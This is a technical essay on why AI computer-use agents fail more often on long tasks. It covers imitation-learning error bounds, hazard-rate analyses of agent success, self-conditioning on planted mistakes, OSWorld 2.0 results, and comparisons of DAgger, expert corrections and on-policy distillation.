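A computer-use agent scored on task completion belongs in the top left cell because it uses the same network throughout a task. Its bound doesn't grow with task length, but it can still be enormous. For 7 billion 16-bit parameters and 145,603 demonstrations, as in Fara-7B's training data, counting every possible parameter setting gives a bound of about 4 million on a failure rate that cannot exceed 1. More refined measures of network complexity would give smaller numbers. The theorem shows how difficulty changes with task length, but it doesn't guarantee a low failure rate for any actual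 agent.

Foster and colleagues also ran experiments in which they varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps. The clone's shortfall stayed roughly constant in a simulated walking task and shrank slightly in an Atari game. But when a small language model had to close a sequence of brackets in the correct order, it failed more often on longer sequences. The researchers attribute this to the task itself, because the teacher needs a more complex policy to keep track of more brackets.

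Many long computer tasks are probably more like the bracket task than the walking task. An agent buying seven items has to remember which ones are already in the basket, so the task requires a more capable policy as well as more steps. Performance can then fall with length even without compounding errors.

### Can the student copy its teacher?

The result without T assumes that some setting of the student's parameters reproduces the teacher exactly. Foster and colleagues ensured this in their experiments by giving student and teacher the same network architecture. The assumption usually does not hold when a computer-use agent is fine-tuned. Fara1.5's larger students came closer to their teacher's scores than the smaller ones did, which suggests that limited capacity is part of the problem.

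Errors also arise when the student lacks information its teacher had. Fara-7B never received the plans that guided its teacher. Suppose such a plan determines which of two tabs to open, and nothing in the student's input indicates the choice. The student can only guess, and after three such choices it has a one-in-eight chance of having followed the teacher throughout. More demonstrations wouldn't improve those odds. Fara1.5's single solver narrows the gap between what the teacher and student know. Human demonstrators also have information the agent lacks, since they can remember screens that are no longer in its input.

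Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied what happens when the student cannot represent its teacher. They say this is likely when information is missing or when a weaker student copies a strong teacher. They compared the teacher's and student's distributions over whole runs using squared Hellinger distance, which is zero when the distributions are identical. In some cases the best available student is close to the teacher, but training with the log loss produces a student whose distance from the teacher is larger by a factor proportional to T.

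An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a teacher always completes its 50-step tasks, any departure from its actions causes failure, and training can produce only two students:

- Student A copies the teacher perfectly in 99% of runs. In the rest, it gives the right action a probability of only 0.001 at each step.
- Student B gives the right action a probability of 0.95 at every step of every run.

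Student A completes 99% of the tasks and student B about 8%. But training minimizes log loss, which is extremely high when something happens that the student assigned a probability near zero. Averaged over all runs, the loss is 3.5 for A and 2.6 for B, so training produces B. On longer tasks, A still fails 1% of the time, while B fails increasingly often.

Other ways of learning from the same data could avoid this amplification, but Rohatgi and colleagues show that the one they analysed is computationally impractical. Any objective that adds up separate losses for each step is subject to a worst-case factor proportional to T, even when a teacher corrects the student during training.

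The conclusion depends partly on the measure of distance. *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026) points out that log-loss training does not minimise squared Hellinger distance, and argues that error grows with length differently under different measures. Foster and colleagues also found that the dependence on length disappears again if the student is close to the teacher in chi-squared divergence, a stricter measure. Student A is far from the teacher by this measure because it gives almost no probability to some of the teacher's runs. A fine-tuned agent could also be far from its teacher if the teacher occasionally did something that the agent almost never reproduced.

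### Does the teacher act consistently?

Teachers are often inconsistent because language models sample their actions and human annotators differ from one another. Foster and colleagues extended their analysis to such teachers and found that the bound still doesn't depend on task length when tasks only succeed or fail. In general, though, cutting the bound to a tenth can take about a hundred times as many demonstrations, compared with about ten times as many when the teacher is consistent.

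The penalty depends on whether the teacher's inconsistency affects the result. Foster and colleagues measure this with a variance, σ², which adds up how much the teacher's random choices change its expected reward. A random choice between two equally good hotels adds nothing to σ², but a random choice between a method that works and one that runs out of steps adds a lot.

Filtering for success should therefore help. In predictable software with a perfect verifier, every run that passes the filter earns the same reward, so σ² is zero for the filtered teacher. The argument is weaker on real websites, where the filter also favours runs in which the site happened to load properly and didn't show a CAPTCHA. The student then sees fewer of these problems in training than it will face in use. This is also covariate shift, but it arises before the agent has made any mistake.

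### Are clicks discrete or continuous?

The reassuring results so far all assume that the student can match the teacher's action exactly, as it can when the actions are words or chess moves. But a learned steering angle will almost never equal the teacher's to the last decimal place. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can come arbitrarily close to a continuous action and still have an exact-match error rate of 100%. At that error rate (ε = 1), the classical bounds give no useful guarantee.

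They then prove that errors in continuous control can grow exponentially with the number of steps, T. In their construction, the error while acting is at least proportional to 1.05ᵀ times the best achievable error on the teacher's data, until it reaches a ceiling. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 11 at 50 steps and about 17,000 at 200. The error grows this way even though the system is stable, meaning that the effects of a disturbance die away when nobody intervenes.

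The proof uses two possible systems that look alike in the demonstrations. Each has a teacher whose corrections keep it stable but would destabilise the other. The learner cannot tell which system it faces, so a policy that imitates the teacher well will destabilise at least one of them, and in that system each small error produces a larger one. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable, but it would not imitate the teacher.

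This result applies when the policy is smooth, responds only to the current state, and has at most a fixed amount of random noise, and when the demonstrations stay within a narrow range. Simchowitz and colleagues found that more complex policies can avoid the problem in their construction, as can ordinary cloning if the demonstrations are varied enough. But if the system is unstable without control, no method that relies only on narrow demonstrations can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case.

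Fara-7B and its successors output click coordinates as tokens, so they choose from a finite set of actions. That alone doesn't put them in the safer category. Simchowitz and colleagues warn that rounding a continuous action leaves a small error that can itself grow exponentially. However, *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) shows that the effect of rounding grows only polynomially if the system is stable and the policy satisfies a smoothness condition.

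For a computer-use agent, the software's response matters more than the format of the action. Suppose the "Search" button on a booking site is 80 pixels wide. A click that lands on the button three pixels from the teacher's click has the same effect, so the error doesn't carry over to the next screen. A click that misses the button may open something else, but this is a discrete mistake of the kind that ε counts.

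Most clicks on links, menus and form fields therefore behave like discrete actions. Dragging a price slider, drawing a shape or trimming a video clip is closer to continuous control, but a slider normally stays where the agent released it, and the next screenshot shows its position. Even many inaccurate clicks would cause the exponential error growth that Simchowitz and colleagues describe only if later actions magnified the errors, which is probably rare in office software.

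*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two remedies for compounding errors in continuous control, neither of which requires a teacher to correct the student repeatedly. One is to have the policy carry out several actions before it observes again, which prevents errors from growing exponentially when the system is stable by itself. The other is to collect better demonstrations by adding random noise to the teacher's actions, so that the data show how it gets back on course. In a simulated running task, enough noise improved cloning about as much as methods that collect data over several rounds.

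The guarantees apply to smooth physical systems, but a developer could try something similar with software. For example, a sandbox might open the wrong month in the calendar before handing control to the teacher, and the student could then train only on the teacher's actions. The student would see how to recover without being trained to make the mistake. This should raise r for mistakes the developer thought to include, though not necessarily for those the student actually makes.

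### What follows for supervised fine-tuning

None of these theorems implies that imitation must fail on long computer tasks. The quadratic bound applies to tasks in which the agent can be penalized at every step, and exponential growth applies to a kind of control that most software doesn't require. A more serious objection is that the student may be unable to reproduce its teacher's behavior, because it is a smaller model or lacks some of the teacher's information. Extra demonstrations reduce the errors that come from seeing too few examples, but do much less for errors that would remain with unlimited data.

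Errors also compound for agents trained with RL. An agent that makes an irreversible mistake at 2% of steps completes 36% of 50-step tasks, however it was trained. RL could still have an advantage because it trains on the situations the agent reaches and rewards task success. In the earlier example, student A succeeds far more often than student B, although B has the lower log loss. But RL would have to find a policy like A through the agent's own attempts, and the theorems on imitation don't guarantee that it would.

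All these results also assume that the agent will face the same kinds of task, in the same software, as its teacher did. The bounds don't cover cases like a redesigned booking site, which can put the agent in an unfamiliar situation on the first screen, before it has made an error. They also don't provide the recovery rate r, which the worked example depends on heavily. Developers can measure r only by letting the agent act and recording what happens after it makes an error.

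## Whether compounding errors limit real agents

Agents fail more often on long tasks than on short ones. Compounding errors, where one mistake makes the next more likely, would explain this, but so would two simpler patterns. An agent might make *steady errors*, with the same small chance of a fatal mistake at every step, so that more steps mean more chances to fail. Or a task might contain a *blocking step*, which the agent cannot do at all, and longer tasks are more likely to contain one.

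Suppose an agent completes half of its 50-step bookings. If it is equally likely to make an error at every step and all the bookings are equally hard, two attempts at the same booking will both succeed about a quarter of the time. If half of the bookings contain a blocking step and the rest are easy, the same half will fail every time, and both attempts will succeed half of the time. Compounding errors are harder to detect, because researchers have to look inside the runs, or plant a mistake in one and compare what follows with a clean run.

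### Longer runs and longer tasks

Awadallah and colleagues found that Fara1.5 succeeded less often on benchmark runs with more steps, at all three model sizes. The decline was steeper on harder benchmarks such as Online-Mind2Web. The larger models, which succeed more often, also tended to take fewer steps, and the researchers interpret this as a difference in efficiency.

The result doesn't show that errors compounded, because the number of steps depends partly on how the run goes. Suppose every booking needs 10 steps, but 30% involve a calendar that the agent cannot operate. The agent completes the other 70% in 10 steps each, but on the calendar bookings it clicks around until it reaches a limit of 100 steps. Every short run then succeeds and every long one fails, although all the tasks were the same length and no mistake led to another. A better test would measure each task's length before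 the agent starts, for example by timing a person doing it.

### A half-life for agents

The research organisation METR measures length this way. In 2025 it published results for AI agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning, along with the time people needed for them. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant *hazard rate* fitted these results fairly well. The hazard rate is the chance that an agent which has not yet failed will fail in the next minute of work, measured in human time. If it is constant, success declines like a radioactive isotope:

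S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here S is the success rate, t is the time a person needs for the task, and h is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed half of the tasks that took people 59 minutes, so by this formula it should have completed 80% of those that took 19 minutes. METR's estimate for 80% success was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. For 99% success, the formula gives a task length of less than a minute.

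A constant hazard rate means that an agent's chance of failing stays the same throughout a task. Ord took this as a sign that long tasks consist of subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes. People's success rate declined more slowly with task length. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard rate would give 6% success at 12 hours, but they achieved more than 20%. People may be better at correcting their mistakes, although Ord noted that combining results from people of different ability could also produce this pattern.

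Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Later analyses had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, which raises t/h to a power κ. When κ is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on. Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that these fits put κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and near 0.37 for people. With κ = 0.7, an agent completes 32% of tasks twice as long as its half-life, compared with 25% under Ord's original formula. It completes 87% of tasks a tenth as long as its half-life, compared with 93% under the original formula.

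Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling hazard rate even if agents don't become more reliable as they work. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard rate on each kind of task, with a half-life of 10 minutes on the hard half of the tasks and 160 minutes on the easy half. Its success rate is 73% on 10-minute tasks, so the first 10 minutes reduce its successes by 27%. Lengthening the tasks from 80 to 90 minutes reduces its successes by less than 5%, because it already fails nearly all the hard tasks at 80 minutes.

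Zhao proves that the usual curves of success against length cannot rule out a rising hazard rate within tasks, and proposes a test that uses repeated runs. If the hazard rate on a task is constant, two attempts at a 30-minute task should both succeed as often as one attempt at an equally risky 60-minute task, because each involves an hour of exposure. If the hazard rate rises, the 60-minute attempt includes a more dangerous second half and fails more often than the pair. In Zhao's model:

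m₂(t) = S(2^(1/k) · t)

Here m₂ is the probability that two attempts both succeed, and k describes how the hazard rate changes within a task. The rate is constant if k = 1, rises if k > 1 and falls if k < 1.

Zhao applied the test to two releases of METR's data and found no model with a clearly falling hazard rate. In the older release, the estimates of k were clearly above 1 for all five of the strongest models. In the newer release, they were clearly above 1 for three of the five models that Zhao could test on runs from separate batches, but for none of ten models when the analysis used only tasks with measured human times. The test also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which cannot be confirmed from the data.

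Even a k above 1 doesn't establish that errors compound. If an agent always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at others, m₂ equals S, and the formula gives an infinitely steep rise in the hazard rate. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that, in METR's data, an agent's repeated runs at a task all ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. This suggests that differences between tasks, including blocking steps, explain much of the failure on METR's tests.

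### Planting mistakes in the record

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, directly tested whether a model's mistakes lead to more mistakes. They gave language models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. Each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total, a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

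Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this test, which had 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have had a better than 50% chance of completing 68. Instead, accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

Either the growing length of the record or the mistakes in it could have caused this decline. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a record containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free record, smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, but models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, even in these larger models, an effect Sinha and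 colleagues call *self-conditioning*. They suggest that it comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation of a text, since the most likely continuation of a record full of wrong answers is another wrong answer.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did not show the effect. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models stayed about as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that RL trained them to reach correct answers, not just continue the text. Another is that the record left out their earlier reasoning, so they approached each turn afresh. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. For models without thinking, removing older turns from the record reduced self-conditioning, but prompting them to reason step by step or recheck their totals did not eliminate it.

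Fara1.5 has some of the features that made models vulnerable in this experiment. Its earlier thoughts and actions stay in its input, few of its filtered demonstrations are full of mistakes, and it runs with its base model's extended thinking switched off. But the models in the adding task got no sign that their total was wrong, whereas an agent that has chosen the wrong date can see the mistake in the next screenshot. Awadallah and colleagues found that switching on extended thinking gave Fara1.5 little or no benefit on web tasks. If self-conditioning were a major cause of its failures, extended thinking might have helped more, although the model hadn't been fine-tuned to use it.

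Sinha and colleagues also looked for similar behaviour in more realistic agent tests, using failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They estimated that agents repeated their earlier mistakes in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks. This evidence is weaker than that from the planted errors, since an agent may repeat a useless search because its record is full of similar searches or because it doesn't know a better one.

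### Long desktop tasks

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tests agents on computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as those in the original OSWorld. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20–24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any of the longer ones.

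A rough calculation helps explain the gap between the best agent's partial score (54.8%) and its completion rate (20.6%). Tasks average about 27 checkpoints. If every checkpoint were equally hard and the agent missed them independently, completing 20.6% of tasks would require passing each checkpoint about 94% of the time, so the partial score would also be about 94%. If the first miss instead made the agent fail every later checkpoint, the same completion rate would give a partial score of about 49%, much closer to the actual 54.8%.

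The scores therefore don't fit isolated errors spread evenly across tasks. But compounding errors aren't the only possible explanation. If the agent made errors at a steady rate and never repaired them, the first one would also spoil everything after it. Blocking steps could produce the same scores if the agent completed the one-fifth of tasks without them and averaged 43% on the rest.

Some short tasks are also hard for agents. The researchers classed a task as hard when five models' average partial score was below 30%. By that measure, 76.3% of the tasks that take people more than two hours were hard, as were 44.4% of those that take less than half an hour. In one booking task, a pop-up keeps moving around the screen. A person closes it easily, but it can block an agent that works from occasional screenshots, because the close button has moved by the time the agent clicks.

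The researchers also read through the runs and found five recurring problems:

- Agents lost track of instructions, missed information that arrived during the task, or guessed when they should have asked the user.
- They reacted too slowly to a screen that was changing.
- They lacked knowledge of specialist software and the files it produces.
- They submitted work without checking it or fixing problems they had noticed.
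- They forgot details from early in the task.

Slow reactions and missing expertise seem to block the agent at particular steps. Forgetting makes long tasks harder even without an earlier mistake. The clearest sign of compounding comes from a purchase-order task in which new chat messages change the budget and the choice of vendors while the agent is working. Once the agent had built an early decision into its plan, it often failed to correct the plan fully in response to later evidence.

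### Recovering from mistakes

In the previous section's worked example, even a modest recovery rate kept success from falling steadily as tasks got longer. XLANG Lab and its collaborators labelled agents' activity in each five-step stretch of their runs. Recovery and repair together made up less than 7% of every model's activity. For Claude Opus 4.7, recovery made up under 2% and repair roughly 3%.

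These shares measure the effort agents spent on repairs, so they don't give the recovery rate. An agent that made few mistakes, or fixed them in a single step, would also spend little time on repairs. That is unlikely to be the main explanation here, since the agents left most tasks unfinished and sometimes noticed a problem without correcting it.

Other tests examine parts of this problem. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) scores an agent on each change from one screen to the next, in some conditions with decoys or a poisoned context. It also describes AgentHijack, which disrupts OSWorld tasks with pop-ups, resolution changes and competing programs. AgentHijack measures how well agents cope with outside disruptions, which may differ from how well they cope with their own mistakes.

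A sandbox would allow a more direct test. Zhao recommends observing the same task at several lengths, with repeated runs and planted errors. For the Lisbon booking, developers could start some runs with the calendar open at the right month and others at the wrong one, then compare how many end in the correct reservation to measure how well the agent recovers. They could also vary the record in the wrong-month runs, so that the agent appears to have opened the wrong month itself in some and to have found the calendar that way in others. The difference in success rates between these two groups would show how much a record of its own mistakes affects the agent.

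## Teacher corrections in situations the agent has reached

In supervised fine-tuning, the student learns from the teacher's actions in situations the teacher reached, while in RL it learns from a reward in situations it reached itself. An RL-trained agent could therefore outperform one trained on demonstrations because of the situations, the reward or both.

Some methods differ from supervised fine-tuning only in the situations they train on. The student acts for at least part of each run, and a teacher supplies the right action wherever the student ends up. If the student opens May instead of March while booking the Lisbon hotel, it trains on the teacher's click back towards March, which may not appear in any of the successful demonstrations. Comparing these methods with supervised fine-tuning gives an idea of how much on-policy data helps by itself.

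### DAgger

The classic method is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which comes from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. For hotel bookings, it would work like this:

1. The teacher completes some bookings, and developers fine-tune the student on the recordings. This first round is ordinary behavioural cloning.
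2. The student attempts more bookings. At each step, the teacher takes control with probability β, and otherwise the student acts.
3. In every situation that comes up, developers record what the teacher would do, even if the student is in control.
4. They add these pairs of situation and action to all the earlier ones and retrain the student on the whole set.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 with a smaller β, and keep the policy that does best in validation.

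Because the old data stay in the set, the student can't fix its latest mistakes by forgetting what it learned earlier.

Ross and colleagues tried this on two video games. In one, the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person demonstrated the steering on a track floating in space. A model trained to copy the person's laps kept falling off, and more laps didn't help because they were all very similar and taught it little about recovering. With DAgger, the model almost never fell after five rounds of one lap each, and after 15 rounds it never fell.

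In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained only on a teacher's demonstrations often got stuck against obstacles. The teacher, a planning program with access to the game's internal state, always jumped from further away, so the demonstrations never showed how to get free. A DAgger student also got stuck during training, but the teacher then supplied the action it would take, and the student eventually learned to escape. The student got about 3,000 units into stages roughly 4,250 units long. It did slightly better when the teacher kept some control in the early rounds, possibly because the teacher freed Mario and the run could reach new situations.

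### What the guarantee requires

Let ε be the share of steps at which the student disagrees with the teacher, measured this time in situations the student reaches. Let u be the task's recoverability, the most that one wrong action can cost if the teacher then takes over. Now start with a run that the teacher controls entirely, and give the student the first step, then the first two, and so on until it controls all T. Each extra step adds to the cost only if the student acts wrongly there, and then by at most u. If εₜ is the disagreement rate at step t, the total is:

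extra cost ≤ Σₜ u · εₜ = uTε

Suppose a booking takes 50 steps, the student errs at 2% of them, and the teacher needs two steps to undo each mistake. DAgger's bound is then two wasted steps, whereas the quadratic bound for a clone with a 2% error rate allows all 50 to be wasted. This comparison somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage because the two error rates come from different situations. The clone's rate applies to the teacher's orderly runs, and a student may find it harder to reach 2% in situations created by its own mistakes.

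If only the final result counts, u is at most 1, and the worst case is Tε, the same form as the bound for cloning. The ability to recover still lowers the bound, because each mistake can be weighted by how much it reduces the teacher's chance of success. If one mistake in ten is irreversible and the others don't reduce that chance, the student's success rate in this example is at most 10 percentage points below the teacher's on a 50-step booking.

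Ross and colleagues proved that DAgger finds a policy that meets the bound, plus a constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. Their proof assumes that the teacher's share of control falls towards zero. It also assumes that the training loss is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, which isn't true of large neural networks. The result is also only as good as the best policy the student could learn from all the situations collected. If the teacher can't recover from the student's mistakes, u can grow with T, and the bound then grows quadratically again.

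DAgger also treats every disagreement as equally bad. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives the example of a car near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert steers straight ahead. This is easy to copy, so a student could reduce its average error by driving off immediately.

In their alternative, AggreVaTe, the student acts until a random step and tries one action, and then the teacher finishes the task. The student learns to choose actions after which the teacher's remaining cost is low. An agent trained this way would learn that reserving the wrong hotel is much worse than opening the wrong month. However, the teacher must finish the task for each action tried, unless the remaining cost can be estimated another way.

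### Handing over partway

In DAgger, the software never carries out the teacher's suggestion while the student is in control, so a verifier can't check whether it would have worked. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) solved this in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* by having the student start each run and the teacher take over at a random turn and finish it. They kept only the successful runs and trained the student on the teacher's turns, with the student's earlier turns as context.

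They tested these *on-policy expert corrections* on coding agents, which search through a program's files, edit them and submit a fix. In one run, the student failed to find a bug in 29 turns. The teacher then found it, wrote a fix and tested it. The benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real software problems and uses hidden tests to check each fix. The table gives results for a 32-billion-parameter student already fine-tuned on 2,000 runs from its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

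| Further training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full teacher runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 full teacher runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 full teacher runs | 40.0% |

With about 3,000 runs in each set, replacing a third of the teacher's full runs with corrections raised the score by four points, or 20 problems. Each score has a margin of error of about four points, so this result alone is only suggestive. Lauffer and colleagues found a similar gap of 23 problems with about 2,000 runs in each set.

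The benefit came from the situations the student reached, not from its own actions in them. When the researchers also trained the 32B student on its own turns in these runs, its score fell from 40.0% to 31.8%, almost back to where it started. Fine-tuning it entirely on its own successful runs made it considerably worse. A 7B student showed neither effect.

Some successful runs also contained bad habits. For example, an agent might solve an easy problem despite reading the same file in small pieces 20 times in a row. Such runs made up less than 4% of the samples, but leaving them in the data cut the 32B model's score to 36.4%. The efficiency check in FaraGen1.5 may be useful for the same reason.

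Lauffer and colleagues also measured how far the student strayed from the teacher it was trained to imitate. They converted the history of each run into a list of numbers representing its content, and compared the two models' histories turn by turn on ten problems. The gap grew sharply from about turn 10 to turn 30, then more slowly. This is direct evidence of covariate shift in real agents, but it doesn't prove that the shift caused their failures, since two competent agents can also solve a problem in different ways.

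A later handover gives the student more time to stray, so it might make the corrections more useful. With equal amounts of data, students scored 31.0% when the teacher took over by turn 6, 32.4% for turns 7 to 15, and 32.6% for turns 16 to 30. The researchers conclude that later handovers are better, but the gap between the lowest and highest scores is eight problems and could be due to chance.

### Scoring the student's own tokens

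In on-policy distillation, the student controls the entire run and the teacher only grades it. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to a chess engine that marks each of a player's own moves as a blunder, a brilliancy or something in between. For every token the student wrote, the teacher calculates the probability that it would have written the same token in the same context. Training uses the difference:

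score = log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

If the student gives a probability of 0.6 to a token that directs its click to the "next month" arrow, and the teacher gives it 0.02, the score is about −3.4, and training makes the token less likely. If the student gives a good token 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the score is about 0.7, and training makes the token more likely. The negative of this score, averaged over the student's own tokens, is the *reverse KL divergence*, which is zero when the two models give the same probabilities.

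Each score applies to a single token and doesn't depend on the tokens after it. In one example, a student model treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The tokens where its reasoning goes wrong receive heavy penalties, but the wrong final answer doesn't, because it follows predictably from the reasoning. Scoring each token gives far more precise feedback than a single reward at the end.

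On-policy distillation can also take little compute, because the teacher reads the student's text without generating its own. Thinking Machines Lab cites results from the Qwen3 team, which started with a language model that scored 55.0% on AIME'24, a set of competition maths problems. RL raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. The saving may be smaller for computer-use agents, which also have to wait for software to respond.

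The method needs the teacher's probabilities, which developers cannot get from closed models such as GPT. A team whose teacher is GPT-5.4, as Microsoft's was for Fara1.5, could use DAgger but not this form of distillation. The student also learns only about tokens it produces. If it never tries the calendar's back arrow, the teacher never scores that click and the student cannot learn it, whereas in DAgger the teacher would supply the click as the correct action. Thinking Machines Lab therefore fine-tuned its student on 400,000 examples before distillation.

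*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that a teacher helps only if it and the student have compatible ways of thinking and the teacher has abilities that the student's earlier training didn't cover. A teacher can score higher than the student on benchmarks without having such abilities.

### A comparison on coding agents

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, May 2026) compared all these approaches on coding agents. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model specialised in coding. The RL method was GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified problems solved, excluding 34 that wouldn't run in the researchers' set-up.

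| Training | Who acts in the training runs | What the student learns from | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | Student | Test results | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Teacher | Teacher's actions | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Teacher's scores | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Teacher takes over partway | Student, then teacher | Teacher's actions | 24.5% | 27.3% |
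| DAgger | Both, turn by turn | Teacher's actions | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Li and colleagues call the version with a single handover "AggreVaTe-style", but it doesn't use the cost of finishing the task. It is closer to Lauffer and colleagues' corrections, except that the student also trains on what the teacher would have done during the student's own turns.

DAgger beat supervised fine-tuning by 4.4 points with the 4B student and 6.4 points with the 8B. It beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 and 3.6 points, or about 18 and 17 of the 466 problems. A lead of that size could be partly luck in a single comparison, but the methods ranked in the same order at both sizes. DAgger also came first on 100 held-out tasks from the training collection. The 4B student scored 17% with DAgger, 16% with distillation and 15% with supervised fine-tuning, and the 8B student scored 19%, 16% and 12%.

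DAgger's lead over supervised fine-tuning can't be attributed to on-policy data alone. The fine-tuned students had only 684 training runs, because the researchers kept only the teacher's runs that passed the tests. For DAgger, they collected five rounds of 512 runs and kept any that ended in a valid submission, right or wrong. DAgger's students therefore probably saw a greater variety of tasks, in addition to their own mistakes.

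A second analysis compared the methods using equal numbers of training samples. On a 100-problem subset of SWE-bench Verified, the 4B student improved to 26% with DAgger, while supervised fine-tuning peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%. This makes the number of samples a less likely explanation for DAgger's advantage. The variety of samples could still explain it, because supervised fine-tuning had 684 successful runs to draw on and probably repeated them at the larger sample budgets.

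Li and colleagues then let each 4B student attempt 100 tasks alone and measured its reverse KL divergence from the teacher. With supervised fine-tuning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. They attribute the rise to covariate shift, which fits because they measured the divergence in situations the student had reached. But training too long on the same few hundred runs could also cause a similar rise.

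Only about 28% of turns in DAgger were "on-policy", meaning that the student took them. The teacher controlled every turn in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% in each of the last three. This schedule does not meet the condition for Ross and colleagues' guarantee, which requires the teacher's share to fall towards zero. But even a few turns by the student can change the rest of a run.

On-policy distillation used only the student's own runs, yet barely beat supervised fine-tuning at 4B. One likely reason is that the untrained 4B student submitted a fix for only about half of the SWE-bench problems, and the researchers discarded runs without a valid submission. After about 3,000 training samples, distillation reached 13% on the 100-problem subset, compared with 20% for DAgger, whose teacher could recover early runs that had gone wrong. Distillation also uses a different training signal,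 so the comparison with fine-tuning doesn't isolate the effect of training on situations the student itself reached.

Much of what every teacher-based method taught the student was to submit a fix at all. Supervised fine-tuning raised the 4B student's submission rate from 52.1% to 97.6%, and DAgger raised it to 97.9%. DAgger's advantage came from better fixes. Claude Opus 4.7, acting as judge, attributed 15.9% of DAgger's failed submissions to syntax or runtime errors, compared with 20.3% for supervised fine-tuning.

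GRPO's low scores don't show that RL works badly for agents. It trained on only 293 tasks, with eight attempts at each and three passes through the set, while the other methods used 2,338 tasks and help from a stronger model. It also started from students that solved only 2% to 5% of the held-out tasks. Developers often fine-tune on demonstrations first so that RL has some successes to reinforce, but GRPO was run without that step.

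### Screen-operating agents

Li and colleagues tested only coding agents and list web navigation among the areas still to be tested. The closest test on computer-use agents is *Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* (2026), by researchers at the AI company StepFun and several universities. The teacher in that paper is the same model as the student, but is given a written guide to the task.

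The student first attempts each training task several times in resettable desktop software. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then reads the successful and failed runs and writes a guide with a plan, the important buttons or files, the traps to avoid, and the signs that the task is complete. For tasks that the student fails alone but completes with the guide, it starts without the guide and takes between 1 and 20 steps. A copy of the student that has the guide then takes over. If the finished run passes both an automatic check and a language-model judge, the student trains on the guided steps without seeing the guide, so it learns to recover unaided. The process then repeats with the improved student.

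The researchers chose early handovers because failures were concentrated in the first part of runs. Agents also kept making the same kinds of mistakes. They declared the task finished too soon, repeated actions that had no effect, looked for menus that didn't exist, or opened the wrong function or dialog.

On OSWorld-Verified, three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters improved from just over 30% to more than 50%. The procedure also trains on expert demonstrations and the student's own successes, so the corrections account for only part of the gain. Some of it may also come from information from Gemini, passed on through the guides. Still, the result shows that handovers are practical with real desktop software.

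Other work on screen-operating agents applies distillation to single steps. In *The Next Screenshot Knows* (2026), a copy of the student sees the next screenshot from a successful recorded run and then grades the student's proposed action. Training keeps the grade only when the student was wrong and the copy's correction matches the recorded action. The student proposes its own actions, but the screens come from a recording. If the recorded run never opened the wrong month, the student never sees that screen, so this method doesn't solve the problem that DAgger addresses. *Learn How to Act from Your Own Interactions* (2026) criticises related work for concentrating on such local decisions and neglecting plans that span several steps.

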